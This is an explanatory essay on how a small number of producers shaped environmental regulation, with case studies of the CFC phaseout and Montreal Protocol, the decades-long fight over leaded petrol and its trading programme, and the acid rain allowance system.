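Du Pont announced its support for an international limit in September 1986, after persuading the Alliance to take the same position. European manufacturers suspected that Du Pont had secretly perfected a substitute, and at first they would accept only a cap that left room for some growth. Du Pont later backed the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut, though it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition and EPA wanted ten. It preferred a fairly weak treaty to a stricter American law. Its support also depended on assurances from US negotiators that the treaty would not give European companies an advantage.

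Because there were few CFC producers, the outcome depended heavily on what Du Pont thought was in its interest. When a company with nearly half of a national market changes sides, legislators can no longer treat the industry as united in its opposition. In an industry of 500 small firms, one firm's change of mind would have gone almost unnoticed. But the same market share would have made Du Pont a formidable opponent if it had expected to lose from a treaty.

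### Was it profit or science?

Du Pont said it followed the evidence. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending production, and Du Pont's senior managers agreed in less than a week. Dwight Bedsole, a Du Pont official, later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

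Similarly, the political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem, which he called an *epistemic community*, had shaped both the treaty and Du Pont's decisions. In his account, the company changed its position because experts it trusted, including its own employees, persuaded it that the danger was real.

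The timing partly supports this view. Both of Du Pont's announcements closely followed scientific assessments, and the second went well beyond what the treaty required. But a phaseout did not necessarily follow from the panel's findings. Falkner points out that Du Pont could have kept defending the 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most companies that used CFCs did. European manufacturers had access to the same research and acted later. Bedsole's testimony is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Du Pont had worked out the commercial consequences two years earlier and did not need to do so again.

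Profit alone does not easily explain the timing either. CFC margins were already poor in 1980 and Du Pont knew of possible substitutes, yet it organised against regulation. Falkner adds that the phaseout was a second-best outcome for the producers. They had fought limits for more than ten years, lost a profitable niche and had to pay for new plants. If a phaseout had clearly been the best way to make money, they would have had little reason to resist it for so long.

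The two accounts explain more together than either does alone. The research, the ozone hole and the lawsuit convinced Du Pont that limits were coming. It then had good commercial reasons to prefer an early treaty that also bound its rivals and created a market for its new products. Even Maxwell and Briscoe, who put the most weight on profit, conclude that the treaty needed the science, the public alarm and the economic incentives. None of the accounts explains the change of policy by the number of producers alone, since that number had changed little since the years of resistance.

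### Fifteen accounts instead of thousands

EPA issued its final rule in August 1988. It gave allowances to the five domestic CFC producers, about ten CFC importers, and the makers and importers of halons. As in the proposal, the thousands of businesses that used the chemicals did not need allowances.

The rule used two kinds of allowance because the Montreal Protocol limited both production and consumption. The treaty defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. A manufacturer therefore needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992) gives the example of a company with 20 kilograms of production allowances and 15 of consumption allowances. The company could make 15 kilograms, and if it then exported five of them to a country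 in the treaty, it received another five kilograms of consumption allowances and could make five more.

EPA could reduce national output just by issuing each company a smaller share of its 1986 baseline: 100% during the freeze, 80% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Du Pont's baseline for consumption, weighted by each chemical's effect on ozone, was 139.4 million kilograms. The 1998 step would have limited the company to 69.7 million kilograms without EPA having to inspect refrigerators.

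EPA had proposed letting companies buy and sell these allowances. According to Nangle, the August 1988 text left the trading provisions for later, but EPA's 1992 account describes the allowances as tradeable. Under the 1992 rule, a company that transferred 100 allowances gave up 101, so each trade slightly reduced the total.

EPA took advantage of the small number of plants to enforce the rules. Producers had to keep detailed plant records, much as EPA had proposed, and report every quarter. If a company failed to keep its records, EPA could assume its plant had been running at full capacity. The agency also considered charging companies for administrative costs but dropped the idea because the programme needed so few resources that collecting the fee would have been a substantial part of the expense.

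The Federal Trade Commission's staff, who reviewed the scheme for its effects on competition, cited EPA's estimate that the paperwork for rules requiring particular equipment or practices in each industry would cost companies $227 million to set up and $122 million a year to run. The paperwork for allowances or fees would cost them $1.0 million to $1.9 million to set up and $1.0 million to $23.6 million a year to run.

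These figures support the administrative claim, but they overstate the effect of having few producers. The expensive option covered many more businesses and also required each one to submit an engineering plan for EPA to review. The cost of a permit scheme for CFC users would be a better comparison, because that scheme would still have involved thousands of firms but would not have required engineering plans.

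### Who should gain from the shortage?

EPA had known for years that a quota could enrich whoever received the permits. *Allocating Chlorofluorocarbon Permits* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981), a study for the agency by the research organisation RAND, compared selling permits to the highest bidder with giving them to various groups. It found that the choice involved trade-offs between administrative cost, economic efficiency and fairness.

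The Federal Trade Commission's staff recommended auctioning the allowances. An auction would send the gain to the Treasury, and EPA would not need to know each company's production costs, as it would to set the right fee. Free allowances might also encourage companies to spend money lobbying for a larger share. Producers had objected that they needed the extra income to develop substitutes. The staff replied that a company could borrow to develop any substitute that was likely to be profitable.

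The staff were also concerned about concentration. With so few producers, a large one might gain by leaving some allowances unused, because the resulting shortage would raise the price of everything else it sold. The producers were also the companies most capable of inventing substitutes, and a successful substitute would reduce the value of their allowances. The staff suggested that EPA keep the power to take allowances from hoarders and give them to others. A market with five sellers is easy to inspect, but those sellers have more power over prices than fifty would.

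EPA kept the allowances free. It doubted it had legal authority to auction them, although the Department of Justice thought it did. Congress later recovered part of the gain from the free allowances with a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. IRS regulations extended related taxes to exports and to stocks that businesses already held.

The government's free allowances are unlikely to be the main reason the producers accepted a phaseout, because Du Pont changed its position in September 1986, more than a year before EPA proposed to give the allowances away. The company may have anticipated this, since RAND had discussed the option in 1981, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe a strategy built on selling substitutes rather than scarce CFCs. The tax also suggests that the producers' influence had limits even after they allied with the regulators.

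### How the users set the pace

In 1990 governments replaced the treaty's 50% cut with a complete phaseout by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. Falkner attributes much of this rapid tightening to what he calls *technological power*, the ability of companies to direct innovation and thereby influence what governments believe is feasible. Officials were unlikely to ban a chemical if they thought hospitals and food warehouses would have no replacement, and they depended on industry to tell them whether one existed.

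CFC producers had much of this power. Thirteen of them pooled their tests of the toxicity and environmental effects of possible substitutes. Du Pont's spending on alternatives rose to over $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. The producers concentrated on two families of related chemicals. *Hydrochlorofluorocarbons* (HCFCs) still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere, so they do less damage. *Hydrofluorocarbons* (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not significantly deplete ozone.

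But producers could not make their customers buy these chemicals, and the industries that used CFCs went in very different directions.

European aerosol companies soon abandoned the producers' plan to supply them with an HCFC, which would have required few changes to their factories. A few brands instead adopted propellants that they could advertise as "ozone friendly", and competitors felt obliged to follow. Most chose hydrocarbons such as butane, which needed more investment at the start but cost less afterwards. The technical risk was small because American companies had made the same change in the 1970s.

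Electronics manufacturers also cut their CFC use quickly, which surprised almost everyone. They used a solvent called CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and in 1987 they regarded it as essential. The US military required it in the products it bought. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from natural ingredients. Other companies redesigned their production so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Du Pont lost what Maxwell and Briscoe describe as the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, and it had no substitute to sell.

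Refrigeration and air conditioning companies were much slower. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. They had worked closely with the chemical companies for decades and waited for them to supply new refrigerants, first HCFCs and later HFCs.

Greenpeace showed that refrigerator makers' reliance on the chemical companies' products was partly a choice. In 1992 it arranged for a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. The larger German companies opposed the design and then copied it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German market for household refrigerators. The design made little progress in the United States, where safety rules effectively kept it out and manufacturers had already committed to HFCs. Large commercial systems everywhere continued to use mainly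 the chemical companies' products.

Users could also slow the phaseout. About 140 million American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and Du Pont planned to stop production in 1994, just as carmakers were introducing a replacement. The carmakers warned of higher repair bills for millions of motorists. The US government, which had been pressing for a faster phaseout, asked Du Pont to continue for another year. Du Pont, the concentrated producer, was ready to stop, and the obstacle was the large number of people who owned cars that used CFCs.

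Limiting a few factories could cap total CFC production, but how hard the cap was to meet depended on thousands of decisions by users. The Montreal Protocol benefited from the variety of users, because each industry that found an alternative weakened the argument that CFCs were indispensable. Users and producers were more successful at winning concessions when they wanted the same thing. In Vienna in 1995, for example, a coalition of HCFC makers and equipment companies secured an exemption that let industrial countries service existing machines with HCFCs for ten years after the 2020 phaseout date.

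### Smuggling and new factories

Regulating factories works only if the government can also control the border. American CFC prices rose as the phaseout approached, and the new tax raised them further. By 1995 the tax on the most common refrigerant was $5.35 a pound. Factories abroad could still make it for much less, so smugglers who evaded the tax could undercut legal sellers and make a large profit. In the mid-1990s, US officials ranked CFCs second to illegal drugs, by value, among goods smuggled through Miami.

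In its Federal Register (1987) proposal, EPA required production rights only for newly made CFCs, since recycling adds nothing to the total. Smugglers later exploited similar exemptions by labelling new CFCs as recycled, which customs officers could not easily detect. Owners of old air conditioners were a ready market. Regulation had been simple because there were few producers, but the many users mattered again once some of them had a reason to buy illegally.

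The other weakness was that the number of producers could grow. To encourage developing countries with low consumption to join, the Montreal Protocol allowed them to delay their cuts by ten years. It also let existing producers make some extra CFCs for export so that those countries would not need to build their own factories, and it banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty. EPA's projections show why membership mattered. With no controls, the agency expected 39.9% of the ozone layer to disappear by 2075. The loss would still be 20.4% if the United States alone halved its use of CFCs, but 3.2% if most other countries halved theirs too.

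China and India nevertheless expanded their production in the 1990s. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the treaty's main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, because they could not easily make the new substitutes. Industrial countries had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help with the transition, but refused to require companies such as Du Pont to license their technology. The fund eventually paid producers to close. In 1999 it promised China alone $150 million to shut down its CFC production in stages. Paying for closures was possible because the number of factories was limited, but the phaseout now depended on more than the five original firms.

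Even a worldwide ban did not end production completely. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that air measurements showed emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since about 2012, two years after the last countries were supposed to have stopped making it. Scientists used further measurements to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam manufacturers using the banned chemical because it was cheaper. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese government took action. The producers this time were small illegal workshops that would not have appeared on any list of licensed companies.

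### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, the HFC that replaced CFCs in car air conditioners warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs using the treaty's existing system of limits on production and consumption. The Kigali Amendment, which took effect in 2019, requires industrial countries to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and developing countries to cut them by 80% or 85% in the 2040s. By 2026 more than 160 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, including China, India and the United States.

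The American politics resembled those of 1986. Chemours, which took over Du Pont's refrigerant business, and its rival Honeywell had developed new refrigerants that affected the climate much less and sold at a higher price. Both companies and the main association of equipment manufacturers joined environmental groups in supporting limits on HFCs. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020, under a president who opposed most climate regulation, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

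EPA again issued allowances to producers and importers and let them trade these. The act sets the national cap at 60% of the baseline from 2024 to 2028 and lowers it to 30% in 2029. In 2025 EPA proposed giving some users more time to change their equipment, but it could not raise the cap without a new law.

This second phasedown involves more companies than the first. Dozens of firms, many of them importers, hold HFC allowances, and China has become the largest producer. Smuggling has also returned. In 2024 US prosecutors brought their first criminal case under the act, against a man accused of driving HFCs across the border from Mexico and selling them online.

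## Why did lead additives last for decades when so few companies made them?

General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Corporation in August 1924 to sell tetraethyl lead. A General Motors laboratory had found three years earlier that the compound stopped engine knock. Du Pont, a large shareholder in General Motors, ran one of the plants that made it. Du Pont began to compete with Ethyl in 1948, PPG's predecessor entered the market in 1961, and Nalco followed in 1964.

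Four companies made lead additives in 1974. Their market was almost exactly as concentrated as the American CFC market in 1986, with an HHI of about 3,000, and Du Pont was the largest firm in both. Du Pont fought limits on lead in court but later supported a phaseout of CFCs, so concentration alone cannot explain how a producer responds to regulation.

The makers had high profits to protect. Every year from 1974 to 1979, Du Pont and Ethyl earned a return on investment more than one and a half times the chemical industry's average. Refiners were the only customers, and they rarely objected to the price because the additive was such a small part of the cost of a gallon of petrol.

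### The deaths of 1924

In October 1924 workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. At least five of them died, and Kovarik counts at least twelve more deaths at Du Pont's and General Motors' plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. Having a single seller did not protect the additive from bans at first, because the deaths were front-page news and the public knew which companies were responsible.

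More than 100 people from industry and public health attended a conference held by the US Public Health Service in May 1925. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, and Frank Howard of Standard Oil argued that the country had no practical alternative to lead. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, told Kettering that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol.

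Company papers support Hamilton. Kovarik found that General Motors had studied alcohol as an antiknock fuel since 1916, and that Standard Oil was already selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. The organisers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives, but they dropped those sessions and finished in one day instead of four or five. According to a history published by the investigative newsroom Type Investigations, refiners could also have raised octane by thermal cracking but did not want to pay for the equipment, when a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon.

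After the conference, the Public Health Service asked six medical experts to investigate, and they had only a few months. They reviewed tests of garage and filling-station workers, which found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of poisoning. Their estimate of the public's exposure relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider and longer use might prove dangerous and said that research had to continue. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

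### Forty years of company research

Research continued, but the industry paid for most of it. Robert Kehoe led the work while he was both Ethyl's medical director and a professor at the University of Cincinnati. He held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can get rid of it, and that it does no harm below a certain level. He put that level at 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood for adults, and doctors used it to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

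The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe's theory in 1965. While trying to measure the age of the earth, Patterson had found that lead contaminated almost everything in his laboratory. He concluded that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for a natural level, and that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Patterson then lost his research funding, and oil industry figures on a university board pressed his dean to dismiss him. Later studies of Arctic ice and ocean sediment supported his findings.

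Type Investigations claims that the founding companies paid for and controlled all research on the health effects of leaded petrol for more than four decades. This is probably too strong, since the Public Health Service published its own study in 1961 of lead in the air of three cities. But nobody else had a research programme as large or as long-running as Kehoe's.

Olson's theory explains why the industry could easily fund this research. Until 1948 Ethyl had no domestic rival that could benefit from Kehoe's work without paying for it. Together, the people breathing the exhaust had a far larger interest in knowing whether it was harmful, but no one person had enough at stake to pay for a laboratory. They also had trouble keeping attention on the issue. Kovarik notes that when lawsuits over leaded petrol reached the courts in 1974, none of the lawyers knew about the controversy of the 1920s.

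The small number of producers only partly explains why lead additives lasted so long. Refiners and motorists liked a cheap product that worked, and scientists found it hard to measure the effects of small doses on people who also took in lead from food and old paint. Congress did not give a federal agency the power to restrict fuel additives on health grounds until 1970. Fifty small companies might have sold just as much of the additive, though they would have found it harder to agree on who should pay a scientist like Robert Kehoe to defend it.

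### How the makers lost in court

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed EPA to control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA proposed limits on lead in 1972. It issued them in November 1973, after the Natural Resources Defense Council sued and a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. The rule was to cut the average lead content of all petrol to 0.5 grams a gallon over five years.

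All four additive makers and the refiners' trade association challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In December 1974, a three-judge panel set the limits aside, with one judge dissenting. EPA then persuaded the full court to rehear the case and won five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

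The case depended mainly on the words "will endanger". The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, and that lead from petrol caused it by itself. The majority disagreed with both points. A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so danger does not require injury. Lead from exhaust is indistinguishable from lead from food once both are in the blood, so nobody could isolate the effect of either. The majority thought it made sense to consider people's total exposure and reduce the source that was easiest to control. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, and refiners could leave lead out of petrol.

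For fifty years, the additive makers' best defence had been that nobody could prove ordinary exhaust was hurting anyone. The court's decision meant that EPA could act on a significant risk without waiting for that proof. But one more vote for the companies would have reversed the result, so the case is poor evidence that a small group of producers is easy to defeat. The industry also gained time, because a series of adjustments postponed the limits until October 1979, when EPA had meant them to take effect from 1975.

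### Why regulate refineries?

The 1970 law let EPA restrict the manufacture of the additive, which only four companies made. EPA instead limited how much of it each refinery could use, even though the country had 268 refineries in 1973 and 324 in 1981 (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*).

A cap on lead additive makers, like the one EPA later put on CFC makers, would have left refineries to bid against each other for a shrinking supply. Small refineries would have struggled because they often lacked the equipment to raise octane without lead. By regulating refineries directly, EPA could give small ones easier limits. About 60% of refineries counted as small, and EPA set five standards for them, ranging from 0.8 to 2.65 grams of lead per gallon.

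Newell and Rogers give the main limits as follows.

| Starting date | Limit on lead | Petrol included in the average |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8 grams a gallon for large refiners, then 0.5 after a year | All petrol |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 grams a gallon | Leaded petrol only |
| 1985 | 0.5 grams a gallon | Leaded petrol only |
| 1986 | 0.1 grams a gallon | Leaded petrol only |
| 1996 | Complete ban | All petrol for road vehicles |

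EPA's limit of 0.5 grams per gallon was an average over all the petrol a refinery made, including unleaded. A refinery making 100 gallons could therefore use 50 grams of lead. If half of the petrol was unleaded, each leaded gallon could contain 1 gram, and if three quarters was unleaded, each could contain 2 grams. EPA had designed the average this way to encourage refineries to make unleaded petrol. Once unleaded petrol was well established, a separate limit on leaded petrol made a large difference because it prevented refineries from concentrating their allowance in fewer gallons.

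The small number of additive makers still helped EPA enforce the limits, because the agency could check the lead each refinery reported against the makers' sales figures. It had no equally good check on refineries' petrol output, and Newell and Rogers report that more enforcement cases involved false figures for petrol than for lead. This supports the administrative claim, since having only a few upstream firms can make monitoring easier even when the law puts the duty on someone else.

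### Why some refiners changed sides

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead limits, and nearly everyone expected it to weaken them. The additive makers said the rules were unnecessary because lead use was already declining. New cars had catalytic converters, which lead destroys, so drivers were moving to unleaded petrol. Small refiners asked for relief from the cost. At first most large refiners also wanted the limits removed.

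But in October 1982 EPA tightened the limits and began to phase out the special treatment of small refiners. Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, says EPA reversed course because the public strongly opposed weaker rules and because refiners that had already invested in making unleaded octane did not want competitors to escape the same expense. New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control about the danger to children also made it hard for the administration to retreat.

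The additive makers opposed the phaseout to the end. They had less to gain from it than the large refiners, which could make high-octane petrol with their own equipment. Newell and Rogers estimate that changes in refining replaced about 70% of the octane lost in the last stage of the phasedown, and other additives replaced the rest. Du Pont could hope to sell its CFC customers a more expensive chemical, but much of what replaced lead was refinery equipment.

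This episode also complicates the political claim. The firms that broke the industry's united front were refiners, which were much more numerous than additive makers. Concentration among the makers did not produce the change and was not enough to stop it.

### Trading lead credits

Small refiners still needed a way to comply, so EPA let refineries average their lead use with each other. This amounted to a market in lead credits, and was the first large programme of tradable pollution permits.

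An invented example shows how trading worked under the limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. A large refinery makes 10 million gallons of leaded petrol, which entitles it to use 11 million grams of lead, but it uses only 9 million. It sells the right to use the other 2 million grams to a small refinery that makes 5 million gallons, raising the small refinery's allowance from 5.5 million grams to 7.5 million. If the small refinery uses its full allowance, the two together use 16.5 million grams in 15 million gallons, which still averages 1.1 grams a gallon. At one cent a gram, the small refinery would pay $20,000.

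Small refiners doubted EPA's forecast that this market would develop quickly. They challenged their interim limit of 1.9 grams, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). The court found that EPA had not given the refiners adequate notice and had little evidence that an untested market would be ready in time.

Traded lead credits rose from about 7% of the lead in use in mid-1983 to more than half in mid-1987. In 1985 EPA allowed refiners to save credits for later, so that a refinery could cut its lead early and have more time to adapt to the 0.1-gram limit. Refiners saved 10.6 billion grams, more than EPA's highest forecast of 9.1 billion.

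Estimates of the savings are approximate because EPA collected no comprehensive data on credit prices. Robert Hahn and Gordon Hester, whose work Newell and Rogers review, pieced together typical prices of less than one cent a gram before 1985 and two to five cents afterwards. They estimated that the programme saved hundreds of millions of dollars. EPA had predicted that saving credits for later use would by itself cut the cost of meeting the 0.1-gram limit by $173 million to $226 million in 1983 dollars. Suzi Kerr and David Maré found that the difficulty of arranging trades reduced the programme's possible efficiency gains by only about 10%.

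Trading also made enforcement harder. Because the limit was a ratio of lead to petrol, anyone who diluted leaded petrol could create credits. At the 1.1-gram limit, 100 gallons contain 110 grams of lead. A large service station could add 10 gallons of alcohol, claim the 121 grams allowed for 110 gallons, and sell the extra 11 grams. EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries. By early 1985 it was also receiving them from 300 alcohol blenders, and a year later from about 600. The blenders' reports contained so many mistakes that EPA's staff had to process them by hand, and meanwhile some invalid credits may have been sold more than once.

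EPA's trouble with the blenders is better evidence for the administrative claim than its forecasts about CFC paperwork, because it shows what happened when the number of regulated businesses more than tripled. The blenders' inexperience was also to blame, and their alcohol was a cheap way to reduce lead. A fixed allowance for each refinery would have prevented the problem without changing the number of refineries.

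Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that limits on refineries caused about 36% of the fall in lead use from 1979 to 1988, or more than half a million tons. The switch to new cars caused most of the rest. So even on the most favourable reading of the political claim, much of the fall came from a change in car engines that had little to do with the number of additive makers.

### One maker left

Producers left because the market was shrinking. PPG stopped making the additive in 1983. If the other three kept their relative sizes, PPG's departure raised the HHI to about 3,900, the same concentration as a market of 2.6 equal firms.

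By 2000 the world's main producer of lead additives was Octel, whose plant was at Ellesmere Port in England. Europe had banned leaded petrol for cars by then, but Octel and Ethyl kept selling the additive to poorer countries. Type Investigations reports that some of these countries added more lead per gallon than had been typical in the West.

Octel, which changed its name to Innospec in 2006, pleaded guilty in American and British courts in March 2010 to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying its lead additive. It agreed to pay about $40 million in penalties, which also covered a breach of the US embargo on Cuba. AVweb's *Avgas Safe* reported that Innospec later told shareholders it would stop making the additive for cars but continue to supply aviation. In July 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

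With so few makers left, the British government could probably have stopped much of the trade by closing one plant. It did not, so each importing country had to end its own use of lead additives. A single producer is easy to regulate only for a government that has both power over it and a reason to act. Most of the people breathing the lead lived in other countries and could not vote in British elections.

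### Why small aircraft still use lead

Petrol for piston-engine aircraft is the only transport fuel in the United States that still contains lead, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to manage its replacement. The FAA's *Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) estimates that 175,000 of these aircraft are flying, and that they burned about 180 million gallons in 2023. This market is much smaller than the one for jet fuel, of which airlines and other jet operators used 25.3 billion gallons, so refiners have little reason to invest in a new aviation petrol.

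Many piston aircraft have powerful engines that need high-octane fuel to prevent severe knock, which can destroy an engine in flight. The standard high-octane fuel is 100LL (for "low lead"). The FAA has supported research on unleaded fuels since the early 1990s, and one industry programme evaluated 279 experimental mixtures. The agency eventually concluded that no unleaded fuel could both meet the 100LL specification and work in every engine.

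Certification adds another difficulty, because an aircraft's approval specifies which fuel it may use, whereas a motorist can legally try any petrol. A fuel developer can apply to have each aircraft and engine model approved for its product, or the FAA can test the fuel itself and authorise it for a large part of the fleet. Owners then have to update each aircraft's documents and put a new label by the fuel cap. Some aircraft may need new pistons or different ignition timing. *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that some could need a new engine.

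Three companies or partnerships have developed high-octane replacements, and the FAA approved one of them, G100UL, for all spark-ignition aeroplanes in 2022. Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), written for a group of organisations, object that leaded fuel is still legal although approved alternatives exist for nearly all piston aircraft. But approved fuels help only pilots who can buy them, and AOPA says that only 212 airports sell any unleaded aviation petrol. None of the developers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, so a pilot who fills up with one may have trouble finding the same fuel at the next airport.

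Congress has also protected the supply of leaded fuel. A 2024 law generally requires airports that sold 100LL in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030 (National Academies, *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline*, 2026). Airports may stop earlier if a replacement meets certain criteria, according to the FAA's draft.

Aircraft owners are numerous and dispersed, but many have far more at stake than the members of Olson's latent groups, so Hardin's distinction between large groups and latent ones applies here. An owner who might have to replace an engine has good reason to join an association and write to Congress. Organisations including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) represent these owners.

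The FAA's *Transition Plan to UL Avgas* (2026), published in July, keeps the goal of ending leaded fuel by the end of 2030, with two more years for Alaska. The 2030 date is better understood as a goal than a forecast, because the plan does not yet contain a full schedule. The agency expects to finish comparing the fuels in 2027 and to publish a more detailed plan late that year. Ryan reported in *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* (2026) that a period of early use would last until mid-to-late 2028. That would leave a little over two years for the national changeover. The FAA's deputy administrator has called the timetable aggressive. In *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* (2026), Ryan also notes that the plan does not specify how many airports must have unleaded fuel before 100LL can disappear.

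Innospec is the only company that makes the additive for the American market. It has told AOPA's president that it wants to leave the business and hopes the transition away from lead succeeds, but will continue production until at least 2030, according to AVweb's *Innospec Wants To Discontinue Producing Tetraethyl Lead (TEL) By 2030*. The fuel expert Paul Millner told AVweb that the process corrodes the equipment, so Innospec would have to decide years in advance whether to replace it, and an FAA request for a few more years of supply might come too late. The FAA warns in its plan that the country might have to turn to suppliers in places such as China.

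## How did a few hundred coal plants make acid rain easier to regulate?

Nobody makes sulphur dioxide to sell, so acid rain had no equivalent of Du Pont or Ethyl, but a fairly small number of power plants released most of the gas. *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) reports that electric utilities produced about 70% of American emissions in 1985, nearly all of it from coal. The dirtiest generating units accounted for 63% of the utilities' share.

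Earlier laws helped keep those units running. From 1971 a federal limit on sulphur dioxide applied only to new plants, which gave companies a reason to keep their old ones. Many companies also built taller chimneys to meet local air quality standards. The smoke travelled hundreds of miles and came down as acid rain in New England, New York and Canada.

In 1990 Congress added Title IV to the Clean Air Act to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The law listed 263 units at 110 plants in 21 eastern and midwestern states for the first phase, which began in 1995. Only 61 operators ran these plants, according to Stavins's *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading* (2005). In 2000 the second phase extended the programme to more than 2,000 units, under a national cap that fell to 8.95 million tons in 2010.

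### How many allowances did a plant receive?

Each allowance permits one ton of emissions. In the first phase, a unit's basic allocation was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units (a measure of heat) in the fuel it burned in an average year from 1985 to 1987.

A plant that burned coal containing 40 trillion Btu a year in that period would get 100 million pounds under the formula. That is 50,000 American tons, so the plant would receive 50,000 allowances a year. If its coal releases 4 pounds per million Btu, the plant has been emitting 80,000 tons a year and is 30,000 allowances short.

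The owner could make up the difference by switching to coal that releases 2.5 pounds or by buying 30,000 allowances. It could also install a *scrubber*, which removes sulphur dioxide from the flue gas. Removing 90% would cut emissions to 8,000 tons and leave 42,000 allowances to sell or save. In the second phase the basic rate fell to 1.2 pounds, which would give this plant about 24,000 allowances.

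Trading saves money when some plants can cut emissions at a lower cost than others. If one plant can remove a ton for $150 and another for $500, the first can remove 1,000 extra tons and sell the allowances to the second for $300 each. The seller gains $150,000, the buyer saves $200,000, and total emissions stay the same.

The allocation depended on past fuel use, so a plant could not get more allowances by burning more coal later. This avoided the loophole that alcohol blenders had used in the lead programme.

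### Monitors, accounts and automatic penalties

A large chimney is a good place to measure pollution. Title IV required each unit to have instruments that continuously measured its emissions. According to EPA's *1999 Compliance Report* (2000), the sulphur dioxide monitors had a median error of 3.0% against a reference test and worked 99.5% of the time. No comparable instrument exists for fertiliser that washes off thousands of farms.

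Allowances existed only as account entries in EPA's computer system. After each year ended, EPA compared each unit's measured emissions with the allowances in its account and cancelled one allowance for every ton emitted.

The lawyers Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Chapter 8. Acid Deposition Control*, explain that Congress wanted penalties to apply automatically. For each ton not covered by an allowance, an owner owed $2,000, without EPA having to demand it, and lost one allowance from the next year's allocation. A plant 1,000 tons short would owe $2 million and lose 1,000 allowances. Buying 1,000 allowances at EPA's 2004 auction would have cost about $273,000.

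All 398 units in the programme in 1999 held enough allowances to cover their emissions. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that compliance stayed close to 100% after the programme expanded.

This record strongly supports the administrative claim, but it also shows that several thousand sources can be few enough to administer. EPA struggled with reports from about 600 alcohol blenders in the 1980s, yet in 2023 the acid rain programme covered 3,236 units at 1,135 plants, according to EPA's *Program Basics*. Reliable automatic measurement seems to have mattered more than having very few sources.

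Congress also made the job easier by leaving out most of the harder sources. Factories, smelters, smaller boilers and diesel engines produced the other 30% of emissions. Joskow and Schmalensee note that these sources were generally smaller and more varied, and that EPA had no systematic record of their past emissions to base allocations on.

### Why did Congress take ten years?

Acid rain became a serious political issue after 1977, and members of Congress proposed many bills in the 1980s to cut emissions by 6 million to 12 million tons. None passed before 1990, although everyone knew which plants were responsible.

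Coal interests had already shown their strength in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The resulting rules required new coal plants to remove a percentage of their sulphur, so a plant needed a scrubber even if it burned low-sulphur coal. This protected miners of high-sulphur coal from competition and gave environmentalists a stricter standard. Midwestern utilities needed few new plants and so escaped most of the cost, while fast-growing western states had to pay to clean coal that was already low in sulphur.

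A law aimed at existing plants would have reversed this result. Ohio's power plants emitted 2.3 million tons a year, more than any other state's. West Virginia's emitted about 1,030 pounds per resident, compared with about half a pound in California. Some bills included a national electricity tax to share the cost of the clean-up, but western and north-eastern states didn't want to pay for the Midwest's pollution.

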